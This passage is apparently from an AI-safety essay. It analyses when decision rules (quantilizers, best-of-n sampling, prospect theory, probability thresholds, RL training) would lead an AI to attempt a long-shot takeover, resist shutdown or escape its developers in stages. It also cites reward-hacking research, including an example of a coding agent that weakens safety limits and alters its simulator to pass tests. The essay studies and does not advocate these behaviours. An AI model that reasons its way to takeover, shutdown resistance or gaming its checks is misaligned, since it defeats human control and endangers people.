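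Repeated choices can also cause harm that isn't apparent from any single choice. Suppose a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and ordinary traders do each half the time. A 0.5-quantilizer can at most double the probability of either action, which is enough to let it choose every trade with certainty. If a computer recorded purchases as 0 and sales as 1, a million trades could spell out any million-bit program. That exact sequence would be 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> times as likely as under the base distribution.

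### Quantilizing over time

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, extended the idea to an agent that moves through a series of situations, or states, and whose actions affect which state comes next. Each state may carry a hidden penalty, and penalties add up over time. The designer assumes that a reference policy, which plays the role of the base distribution, would incur an average penalty of at most η. The agent then picks the policy with the best guaranteed result, which means that it maximises

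average reward − η × (the largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's share of time there to the reference policy's share).

An agent following this rule can spend more time than the reference policy in useful states, but the penalty rises with how much it over-visits the state it over-visits most. Kosoy (2018) proves in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so the calculation stays manageable as the number of states grows. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions lead from one state to another and discounts future rewards at a constant rate.

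Kosoy's approach deals with decisions that affect each other, but it assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm in each state. It would miss the program hidden in the trades unless the states recorded the whole sequence of trades.

Capping the ratio has a different effect from penalising it. With a cap of 100, the agent in the test gamble attacks once in 10,000 decisions, however large the prize. With a penalty at a fixed rate η, a large enough prize can justify any departure from the reference policy, so the payoff-driven gamble returns. Suppose cooperating yields 100 units. Attacking with probability *m* then gains 99,900*m* units and incurs a penalty of 1,000,000*m* × η, so the agent attacks every time if η is below about 0.1. If the prize were ten times as large, it would attack every time for any η below about 1.

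### When quantilizing beats imitation

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked when a quantilizer is the best choice for a designer who has specified only part of what matters. In Carey's model, an action's true value is the explicit reward the designer specified plus a hidden reward, which can be negative. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution, and their average hidden reward is at least −*k*. The best strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed performance. Which strategy that is depends on what the hidden reward could be.

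| Hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantilizing |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Optimising the explicit reward, or imitating |
| Has no limit in either direction | Imitating |

If the hidden reward is never positive, a quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its average explicit reward minus *k*/*q*. Reducing *q* from 1 to 0.01 raises the possible hidden loss from *k* to 100*k*, so it is worthwhile only if the average explicit reward rises by more than 99*k*.

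In the version of the test gamble that pays 100 units, imitation averages about 100.1 units and the 0.01-quantilizer about 110. The quantilizer has the better guarantee only if *k* is below about 0.1 units. If attacks are the only source of hidden loss and happen once in a million decisions, *k* is that low only when an attack does less than about 100,000 units of harm. An attempted takeover would presumably do far more, so imitation is safer. The quantilizer gains nothing worthwhile here because attacking is the only alternative to ordinary cooperation. A real job would also offer better and worse ways to cooperate, and a quantilizer is useful because it picks among the better ones.

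Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, giving each system a flawed explicit reward:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the explicit reward was for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should move forward without falling, but the explicit reward was for leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the score, and the hidden reward penalised a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers.

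Systems trained to maximise the explicit reward exploited the flaw every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than these systems in all three games.

Quantilizers compared less favourably with imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly outperformed a system that imitated all the human play, but quantilizers with larger values of *q* barely improved on it. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, although Pinball was the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that trained systems only approximate a quantilizer, which may weaken the guarantees in practice. The experiments show that quantilizing can prevent crude exploitation of a bad reward, but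 they include no rare, disastrous action, so they don't test the bound that matters for long shots.

### How small should *q* be?

Armstrong identified several ways a quantilizer can fail. If *q* is too large, the agent picks mostly mediocre actions, and if *q* is too small, every action in the top fraction may be harmful. If scoring highly requires doing harm, the designer has chosen a terrible utility function, and no value of *q* gives good results.

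Armstrong considered an alternative that chooses among actions whose expected utility is within a set percentage of the maximum. If utility is linear, an agent using this method would attack every time in the test gamble, because attacking would be the only action within 10% of the maximum. Armstrong thought the method would work best when utility is capped and the agent has an easy, safe way to reach the cap.

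A more fundamental objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimiser limited to strategies with short descriptions. The argument measures *q* in bits. Picking one option in 100 takes about 6.6 bits of information, and picking one in a million takes about 20. If a strategy takes *n* bits to describe, roughly one random strategy in 2<sup>*n*</sup> will carry it out, so a quantilizer with *q* around 2<sup>−*n*</sup> can do about as well as a perfect optimiser restricted to *n*-bit strategies. That optimiser can also do about as well as the quantilizer, by using its *n* bits to pick a good strategy from a long numbered list of random ones. One critic concluded that quantilizing is no safer than restricting an AI's outputs, which researchers had already judged inadequate.

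With 6.6 bits, the agent can't reliably select an attack that happens once in a million decisions, but with 20 bits it can. However, the comparison with a general optimiser assumes that the base distribution consists of more or less random strategies rather than human behaviour. How small *q* has to be depends on how good the base distribution already is. Almost all random movements of a robot's joints would leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer choosing among them would need an extremely small *q* to make coffee. If people steering the robot by joystick make coffee half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer based on their attempts would do better than they do, using only two bits of selection.

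### Whose ordinary behaviour?

A base distribution copied from people can contain desperate acts. In the test gamble, the bound on the quantilizer's chance of attacking stays the same as the reward for cooperating changes only if the rate of attacks in the base distribution also stays the same. People who receive a fair wage might almost never attempt a hopeless revolt, while people facing death might do so quite often. If one person in 200 would attack in the shutdown version, a 0.01-quantilizer would attack half the time. If one in 100 would, it would attack every time. The quantilizer would then take the nothing-to-lose gamble because the people it learned from sometimes do, even though its rule hasn't changed.

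A quantilizer could also choose milder long shots over sensible work. Suppose 1% of human decisions are speculative schemes that probably fail but have a high average payoff. A 0.01-quantilizer with linear utility would pick only from these schemes.

An online post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests building the base distribution from a language model trained on human writing. A developer would ask the model how a good person would accomplish a task, draw many answers and return one of the best. The post argues that this gives little advantage over using the model directly. An unusually good answer might come from the model imitating a brilliant biologist or a deceptive AI posing as one. Both are rare in ordinary text, so choosing a smaller *q* makes both more likely. A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimisers when the base distribution is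 safe, and that an unsafe base distribution is a bigger problem than the selection.

Even without any ranking, a prompt can act as a strong filter. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) suggests treating a language model as a quantilizer with a very low *q*, equal to the likelihood that a human would have written the prompt. If people would write a prompt once in a billion times, the quantilizer's guarantee offers almost no protection, because it allows the behaviour that follows the prompt to be a billion times as likely as in human writing generally.

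### Best-of-*n* sampling

Developers already use a method that closely resembles quantilizing, called best-of-*n* sampling. A language model produces *n* answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. No answer can become more than *n* times as likely as it is in a single sample, so *n* corresponds to 1/*q*. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being an attack and attacks score highest, best-of-100 returns an attack about once in 10,000 times, just as the 0.01-quantilizer does.

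Unlike a quantilizer, best-of-*n* becomes less cautious as computing power grows. Best-of-10,000 returns an attack about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000,000 about 63%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about flaws in scoring. Best-of-*n* can return only what the original model might have produced, but its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how likely the model was to produce it and how many samples the developer draws.

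In reward hacking, a system gets high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the quality of best-of-*n* answers rises and then falls as *n* grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold, beyond which more selection distorts the answers without improving them.

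*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a remedy that is effectively a quantilizer, though it doesn't use the term. The method draws *N* answers, keeps the best 1/*M* of them and returns one of these at random. With *N* at 10,000 and *M* at 100, it keeps the top 100 answers. There is about a 1% chance that these include an attack and, if so, a 1% chance of picking it, so the method returns an attack about once in 10,000 times. Drawing more samples brings the method closer to a 0.01-quantilizer without making attacks more likely.

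Sriraman and Block prove that the possible damage from scoring errors grows with *M* in their method, whereas in best-of-*n* it grows with the number of samples. They also prove that best-of-*n* is close to optimal if the developer chooses *n* well. But they measure success by how often people would prefer an answer to one from the original model, so a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one each count as one loss. The result helps explain why best-of-*n* works well for everyday tasks, but it is little evidence about rare disasters.

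A softer method draws from the *n* candidates at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Several settings raised this by eight or nine percentage points, but no single setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. Unlike a quantilizer's choice, soft selection also depends on the size of the prize. Under the usual exponential weighting, an attack that scored 100,000 against 100 for cooperating would be chosen almost every time it was among the candidates.

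### Competence and catastrophe

Quantilizers rest on the idea that ordinary behaviour is fairly safe and that strong optimisation makes an AI dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this for objectives that depend only on the outcomes an AI brings about. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence.

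They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would probably never write a change that anyone accepted. A highly capable agent told to reduce outages and pass safety simulations might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed. Recorded outages would fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise.

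Their main theorem concerns how much a designer would have to tell such an agent to make it safe. It has the form

information needed ≥ *d* / *p*.

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and *d* is the gap between acceptable performance and what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. Any particular future is very hard to bring about exactly, so *p* is tiny and the designer needs a huge amount of information. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them in case some proved unattainable.

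The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a very strong assumption, because someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one would be too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value but one group's value reveals nothing about another's. They argue that the information needed could still be enormous, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

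Their Goldilocks' Law also supports limited optimisation. They start from policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, and let the agent depart from these only slightly in pursuit of an imperfect objective. They prove that even if the designer can convey very little information, some objective and some strength of optimisation give better results than no optimisation at all. The proof doesn't provide a way to find either one, so the designer faces the same difficulty as in choosing *q*. Their method also penalises departures from the starting policies instead of capping the probability of each action, so it doesn't provide a quantilizer's bound on a single rare attack.

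The result also shows a trade-off between safety and usefulness in choosing a base distribution. Random behaviour is safe because a successful attack takes many correct steps in a row, but for the same reason it almost never accomplishes anything useful. Human behaviour is a much better starting point for useful work, but humans are already competent enough to do serious harm.

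## What happens when an agent weights probabilities unevenly?

Most of the agents so far weight each outcome by its probability, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a prize counts for a ten-thousandth as much as the prize itself. Many people instead pay more for lottery tickets than the tickets return on average, and more for insurance than they can expect to claim. An agent that gave small chances extra weight in this way might find the test gamble even more attractive than a linear maximiser would, while an agent that gave them less weight might refuse it.

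### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 as a description of how people actually choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it into the form that most researchers now use. It departs from expected utility in four ways:

- People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they already have, rather than by their total wealth.
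- Sensitivity falls with distance from the reference point, so the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. The same is true of losses.
- Losses matter more than gains of the same size, which is known as loss aversion.
- People overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones.

To measure these effects, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money in three one-hour sessions. Using the median estimates, the value of an outcome *x* is

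*v*(*x*) = *x*<sup>0.88</sup> for a gain, and

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)<sup>0.88</sup> for a loss.

The weight of a probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>,

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain has a weight of 5.5%, a 50% chance has a weight of 42% and a 99% chance has a weight of 91%. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. The students would typically accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could win at least $202.

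The 1979 version weighted the probability of each outcome separately, which could lead to absurd choices. Suppose a lottery has 100 equally likely prizes, ranging from 9.00 to 9.99 units. If each 1% chance has a weight of 5.5%, the weights add up to about 550%, and the agent prefers the lottery to a sure 10 units, which is more than any of the prizes. The 1992 version instead applies the weighting to the chance of getting at least a certain amount. The weight of a prize is then

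*w*(chance of that prize or better) − *w*(chance of something better).

In a gamble with no losses, these weights add up to 100%, so the agent takes the 10 units. These models are called rank-dependent because an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others. The test gamble has only one winning outcome, so both versions give it the same value.

### Four attitudes to risk

The theory predicts that the same person will seek some risks and avoid others. The table gives the students' median valuations of gambles on $100.

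| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | Worth a sure $14, so they seek risk | Worth a sure $78, so they avoid risk |
| Losing $100 | As bad as a sure loss of $8, so they avoid risk | As bad as a sure loss of $84, so they seek risk |

Tversky and Kahneman found this fourfold pattern in 22 of the 25 students. Overweighting a small chance explains why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Underweighting a large chance explains why they prefer a certain gain to a probable one, but would rather risk a probable loss than accept a certain one.

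A long-shot rebellion can appeal to both risk-seeking attitudes. It offers a small chance of a very large gain. If the alternative is shutdown, and the agent regards that as a loss, rebelling also replaces a certain loss with a very likely one.

### The test gamble as a gain

Suppose the agent's reference point is 0 units, so attacking can bring only a gain or nothing. The calculation has three steps:

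1. The prize of 1,000,000,000 units has a value of 1,000,000,000<sup>0.88</sup>, or about 83 million.
2. The 1 in 10,000 chance has a weight of about 0.0036, which is 36 times its actual size. Attacking therefore has a value of about 300,000.
3. The sure amount with the same value is 300,000<sup>1/0.88</sup>, or about 1.7 million units.

This is about 17 times the gamble's expected value of 100,000 units, so the agent is much keener to attack than a linear maximiser is. It attacks whether cooperating yields 100, 50 or 0 units. The probability weighting causes this keenness. Without the weighting, the curve of the agent's value function would reduce the gamble's value to about 28,500 units.

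### Loss aversion and certain losses

The agent still attacks even if it is loss-averse and already regards the 100 units as its own. Its reference point is then 100, so a failed attack feels like a loss. That loss contributes about −129 to the value of attacking, while the chance of winning contributes about 300,000.

The effect of loss aversion is easier to see with smaller prizes. The table shows the smallest prize for which each agent attacks at odds of 1 in 10,000.

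| Cooperating pays | Linear maximiser | Prospect-theory agent with a reference point of 0 | Prospect-theory agent with a reference point of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| 50 units | 500,000 | 30,000 | 61,000 |
| 0 units | Any prize | Any prize | Any prize |

Giving the agent something it feels it owns more than doubles the prize needed to tempt it, but it still attacks for a much smaller prize than a linear maximiser does. Punishing failure also has a limited effect. With a payment of 100 units and a reference point of 0, the penalty for a failed attack would have to be about 669,000 units to deter the agent, compared with about 99,900 for the linear maximiser.

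The agent takes more risks when it faces a certain loss, especially if its odds of avoiding that loss are moderate. Suppose it would lose 100 units if shut down, while resisting offers a 40% chance of losing nothing and a 60% chance of losing 200. It would lose 120 units on average by resisting, so a linear maximiser would accept shutdown. The prospect-theory agent resists because it gives the 60% chance a weight of only 52% and treats a loss of 200 units as less than twice as bad as a loss of 100.

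This effect nearly disappears at long odds. If resisting has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding the loss, the agent will resist only if it would lose less than about 100.28 units by failing, compared with 100.01 for the linear maximiser. So in the shutdown version of the test gamble, the fear of a certain loss gives this agent only a slight extra reason to attack, and almost all the rest of its reason comes from the prize.

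### How far can the estimates be stretched?

These calculations go far beyond the evidence. The smallest probability the students faced was 1%, and the largest prize was $400. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

The formula predicts that doubling the prize doubles the valuation. Yet even at a 1% chance of winning, the students' median valuation rose only from $10 to $12 when the prize doubled from $200 to $400. If valuations keep rising this slowly, the test gamble will be worth much less than 1.7 million units.

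People may also ignore very small chances. Kahneman and Tversky allowed for this in 1979 and noted again in 1992 that people might either greatly overweight such chances or neglect them. An agent that gave a 1 in 10,000 chance no weight would cooperate for any positive payment.

Overweighting of small probabilities can persist when the stakes are high. Kachelmeier and Shehata ran an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value.

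Other researchers have fitted the same formulas to their own data and obtained different exponents. The table uses the 1992 medians and estimates from Abdellaoui; Bleichrodt and Pinto; Wu and Gonzalez; and Camerer and Ho.

| Source of the estimates | Value exponent, α | Weighting exponent, γ | The test gamble is worth a sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdellaoui | 0.89 | 0.60 | 2,000,000 units |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 0.88 | 0.61 | 1,700,000 units |
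| Bleichrodt and Pinto | 0.77 | 0.67 | 330,000 units |
| Wu and Gonzalez | 0.52 | 0.71 | 3,400 units |
| Camerer and Ho | 0.37 | 0.56 | 860 units |

The agent attacks in all three versions with any of these estimates, but only with the first three does it value the gamble more than a linear maximiser does. For a tiny probability, *w*(*p*) is close to *p*<sup>γ</sup>, so the gamble is worth about

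*p*<sup>γ/α</sup> × prize.

This is larger than the expected value, *p* × prize, when γ is smaller than α. So the agent is keener than a linear maximiser on very long shots if its overweighting of small chances outweighs its declining interest in larger prizes.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

The same comparison of exponents determines how the agent responds to the St. Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 unit to the expected value, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. The expected value is therefore infinite, but few people would pay much to play.

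Expected utility theory can explain this with a utility function that flattens quickly enough, such as a logarithm. Blavatskyy (2005), in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, showed that prospect theory brings the puzzle back. In the agent's valuation, the contribution of the *n*th toss is roughly proportional to

2<sup>(α − γ)*n*</sup>.

The total is finite only if α is smaller than γ. With the 1992 estimates, each toss contributes about 21% more than the one before, so the agent would pay any price to play. Blavatskyy found the same problem with the estimates from six of eight well-known studies. Requiring α to be smaller than γ would solve it, but the restricted theory might no longer describe people's choices better than rival theories do.

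Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, proved that when α is larger than γ in prospect theory, some gambles with a finite expected value are infinitely valuable to the agent. Excluding gambles with an infinite expected value, on the grounds that nobody can offer them, therefore does not keep the value of every gamble finite. It does in expected utility theory if the agent's utility function is concave.

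Suppose a lottery's chance of paying more than *x* units is 1/*x*<sup>1.25</sup>, for any *x* of at least 1. The average prize is 5 units, and the chance of winning more than a million is about 1 in 32 million. With the 1992 estimates, this lottery has infinite value to the agent, who would give up a sure billion units to play it.

The value is finite if the gamble has a largest possible prize, as the test gamble does, or if the value function has an upper limit. Rieger and Wang also suggest a different weighting function, whose slope stays finite as probabilities approach zero. Its simplest version never weights a probability at more than three times its actual size. The test gamble is then worth at most about 99,000 units to an agent with a value exponent of 0.88. This is slightly less than its expected value but still far more than the payment for cooperating, so removing the infinite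 values doesn't stop the agent from attacking.

### Gamblers who change their plans

When an agent can gamble repeatedly, probability weighting can make it abandon its plans. Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, studied a gambler who can make up to five even bets of $10 and judges the evening by total winnings or losses. With the 1992 estimates, the gambler stays out of the casino. With weaker loss aversion and stronger probability weighting, the gambler enters, planning to continue while winning and stop after a loss. This plan limits losses and keeps a small chance of a large win, and the gambler overweights that chance.

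The gambler doesn't stick to this plan. At the start, the chance of winning all five bets is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which the gambler weights as about 9% when γ is 0.65. After four wins, the chance of winning the fifth bet is 50%, but the gambler weights it as only 44%. Trying for the large win seemed worthwhile at the start but now seems too risky, so the gambler takes the $40 and leaves. After losses, a gambler who had planned to stop keeps playing.

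Barberis distinguishes gamblers by whether they foresee that they will want to abandon their plan. Naive gamblers don't, so they enter the casino and abandon it. Those who foresee it but can't commit to the plan stay away. Those who foresee it and can commit, for example by leaving their bank card at home, can enter and keep to the plan.

Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End*, proved a more extreme result. If small, lopsided gambles are always available, a naive prospect-theory agent never stops gambling, even when it loses money quickly on average. At every moment, it can plan to stop if it loses a little more and to continue if it wins. The agent finds this plan attractive because it combines a likely small loss with an unlikely large gain. When the small loss comes, the agent makes another plan of the same kind instead of stopping.

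The result requires probability weighting to be stronger than loss aversion, as it is with the commonly used estimates. For example, a single-number bet at French roulette has a 1 in 37 chance of winning 35 units and otherwise loses 1, so it loses about 2.7% of the stake on average. An agent who has the 1992 estimates and measures gains and losses from current wealth values the possible win at about 2.18 and the possible loss at about −2.02, so the agent plays. Ebert and Strack found that if Barberis's casino offered single-number bets instead of even bets, an agent with these estimates would never choose to stop, however long the casino stayed open.

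By comparison, a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would refuse all such bets. Even one that strongly prefers risk would stop if the losses were large enough and the outcomes varied little enough.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017) showed in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context* that the naive agent may stop voluntarily if it can randomise its decisions. Ebert and Strack's later paper, *Never, Ever Getting Started*, considers an agent that foresees its changes of mind but can't commit to a plan. With realistic estimates, this agent never gambles or invests, however high the expected gains.

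These results apply most directly to an agent that can take many small risks and survive the failures. If a failed rebellion leads to shutdown, the agent gets only one attempt and has no later decisions to foresee. Knowing that it is inconsistent would then give it no reason to refuse the test gamble.

### Weighting small chances down

An agent can also give small chances of good outcomes less weight than their probability. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe three bets with the same expected utility:

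- Bet A has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 1.
- Bet B has an even chance of winning 1,000,010 or losing 1,000,001.
- Bet C has a one in a million chance of winning about 5.5 million, and otherwise loses 1.

Each bet has an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them, though most people would not be. An agent that cares especially about its worst outcomes would prefer bet A to the other two.

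In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that such an attitude can be rational. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements. For a gamble with two outcomes, its formula is

value = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × (*u*(better) − *u*(worse)),

where *u* is utility, *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, the agent is cautious, and an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. Bet A is then worth 1.75, bet B about −500,000 and bet C almost exactly −1. The chance of winning millions in bet C adds almost nothing.

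The theory also allows a common pattern of choices that expected utility can't explain. In an example the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, choosing the riskier option means trading an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so an expected-utility maximiser must choose it both times or neither time. An agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup> and square-root utility makes the same two choices as most people.

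In the test gamble, an agent with linear utility and *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup> gives a 1 in 10,000 chance a weight of 1 in 100 million, so attacking is worth 10 units. The agent cooperates when offered 100 or 50 units but attacks when the alternative is shutdown. If the prize were a hundred times larger, attacking would be worth 1,000 units, and the agent would attack rather than take 100 units.

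An expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of its resources would give the same results, because (*p*√*x*)<sup>2</sup> = *p*<sup>2</sup>*x*. The two agents would make the same choice about any single long shot if they owned nothing, but they can choose differently once they have savings. If both own 1,000,000 units that they will keep even if the attack fails, the square-root agent attacks, because another 100 units matter little to it. For the risk-weighted agent, attacking still adds only 10 units, so it cooperates.

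However, the risk-weighted agent demands a lot to cooperate when its odds of takeover are good, because squaring the probability makes long shots much less attractive but doesn't reduce how much the agent values an enormous prize. In Forethought's case of a 50% chance of takeover and a 51% chance of payment, squaring gives weights of 0.25 and 0.26, so the agent would demand about 96% of the universe, while the CARA agent would accept about $394.

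### Ignoring chances below a threshold

If an agent gives zero weight to any chance below some threshold, no prize can make up for odds below it. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below about 1 in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy middle-aged man doesn't worry about his similar chance of dying within a day. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended modern versions of this idea.

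In the test gamble, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 removes the motive for both payoff-driven and nothing-to-lose gambles, as Armstrong's anti-Pascaline method does.

Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes building such a threshold into AI agents to protect them from manipulation. If an agent's utility has no upper limit, a stranger can get it to do something harmful by promising a large enough reward, even if the agent thinks the promise is almost certainly false. An agent with a threshold can dismiss the promise.

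The hard part is choosing the threshold. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a fixed threshold could rule out everything, since every result of a large lottery may be very unlikely. Smith's answer, as Razdan describes it, is to let the threshold vary between decisions but never exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. Razdan adds a lower limit, which is the chance that the agent's own reasoning is badly broken. Razdan argues that any hypothesis less likely than this isn't worth considering, because a malfunction would always better explain the evidence for it.

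This argument would also justify ignoring good evidence. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in a million chance that its senses have failed, and a one in ten million chance that a particular lottery ticket will win. If the agent then sees that ticket's number printed in the newspaper as the winner, it should believe the ticket has won. A malfunction could have made it see any of ten million numbers, so it poorly explains why the agent saw that one. Evidence can make a very unlikely hypothesis probable, and a rule that permanently discards such hypotheses would prevent an agent from learning from that evidence.

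Razdan's lower limit would not stop the test gamble either. Razdan suggests that the chance of broken reasoning in a well-designed system might be 1 in 10 billion or less, and a threshold that low would not exclude the attack's 1 in 10,000 chance. Raising the threshold above 1 in 10,000 would make the agent cooperate, but like the self-driving car that one of Armstrong's readers imagined, the agent would also ignore disasters with the same probability. Razdan replies to a similar worry that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than a malfunction. That reply may hold for a threshold of 1 in 10 billion, but it does not justify one high enough to stop the test gamble.

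### Dividing and repeating risks

The philosopher Petra Kosonen has examined how rules of this kind depend on the way a risk is divided up and how often it is repeated. In the test gamble, an agent with a threshold of 1 in 20,000 ignores any outcome less likely than that. If it sees one kind of victory, with a 1 in 10,000 chance, it takes it into account and attacks. If it distinguishes five kinds of victory, each with a slightly different prize and a 1 in 50,000 chance, it ignores all of them and cooperates, even though the total chance of victory is the same. Armstrong's method avoids this problem because it considers the total chance of exceeding a given utility, however many outcomes contribute to it.

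Attacks that happen in stages are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent's threshold is 1 in 1,000, and that to win it must escape from its developers' computers and then seize resources, with a 1 in 100 chance of success at each stage. As a single plan, the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the agent ignores it and cooperates. But if the agent has already escaped, perhaps by accident, the remaining chance is 1 in 100. This is above the threshold and makes continuing worth 10 million units, so the agent carries on with an attack it would not have planned.

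An agent that reasons backwards from the last stage would attack from the start. It would value being free at 10 million units. Its 1 in 100 chance of escaping is also above the threshold, so it would value an escape attempt at 100,000 units. The threshold therefore protects against multi-stage attacks only if the agent judges whole plans from the beginning and sticks to its decision.

Judging everything together also has a drawback, because repeated small chances add up, as they do for Armstrong's agent. If each copy of the agent ignored its own 1 in 10,000 chance, all the copies would cooperate. But if 11 or more copies with independent chances chose one policy for all of them, they would all attack.

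### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that these difficulties are part of a more general problem. There are three ways for a theory of choice to treat the devil's exchanges from the first section, each of which offers a far larger payoff at slightly worse odds:

- It can recommend every exchange and therefore the last ticket over the first, which makes it reckless.
- It can reject some exchange however much the payoff grows, which makes it timid.
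- It can recommend every exchange but still prefer the first ticket to the last. The theory is then intransitive, meaning that it can prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C.

The choice between recklessness and timidity applies to any theory that ranks uncertain options, including those that reject expected utility. Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates is reckless, because its value function has no upper limit and it gives some weight to every chance above zero. The risk-weighted agent with linear utility is also reckless. It squares probabilities, but a large enough prize can still make up for any chance above zero. A probability threshold makes an agent timid instead, because no prize is large enough to compensate for a drop in a ticket's chance from just above the threshold to just below it.

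An agent with intransitive preferences can be led step by step into a gamble that it would refuse if offered it directly. This is a problem for intransitivity, which might otherwise look like the easiest option to accept because it lets an agent make sensible-looking choices both at each step and overall. Suppose an agent has a sure 100 units, ignores differences in probability of less than 1%, and is offered 1,000 exchanges in a row. Each exchange increases the prize by about 1.6% and cuts the chance of winning by about 0.9%. The agent accepts them all and ends up with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion units, which is the test gamble. If it still prefers a sure 100 units to that gamble, it will pay to exchange it back, and the process can start again.

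The first section showed that an agent can take the test gamble without being reckless. The risk-weighted agent is reckless but refuses the gamble. It would give up any sure payment for a chance at a large enough prize, but it turns down a billion units at these odds for a sure payment of 50.

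## Does reinforcement learning produce agents that gamble?

Each agent in the earlier sections follows a rule that a designer or theorist wrote down. A learned policy instead comes from training, which adjusts a neural network's parameters until its behaviour earns high reward. Whether the resulting system would take the test gamble depends on what its training included and on how it generalises to unfamiliar choices.

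### How reward shapes a policy

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The standard objective in reinforcement learning is to make the average total reward as high as possible:

average of (*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …),

where *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. This objective is risk-neutral.

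Policy-gradient methods, a family that developers use to train language models, work roughly as follows:

1. The system acts many times, choosing actions with the policy's current probabilities.
2. For each action, the training program adds up the discounted rewards that followed.
3. It subtracts a baseline, usually the average result in that situation.
4. It makes actions with above-average results more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the difference.

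Suppose a system in the test gamble nearly always cooperates for 100 units, so the baseline is about 100. A failed attack scores 100 below the baseline and makes attacking slightly less likely. A successful attack scores 999,999,900 above it and makes attacking more likely, with an adjustment about ten million times larger. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the adjustment favours attacking by about 99,900 units, so with enough experience, training would produce a system that attacks.

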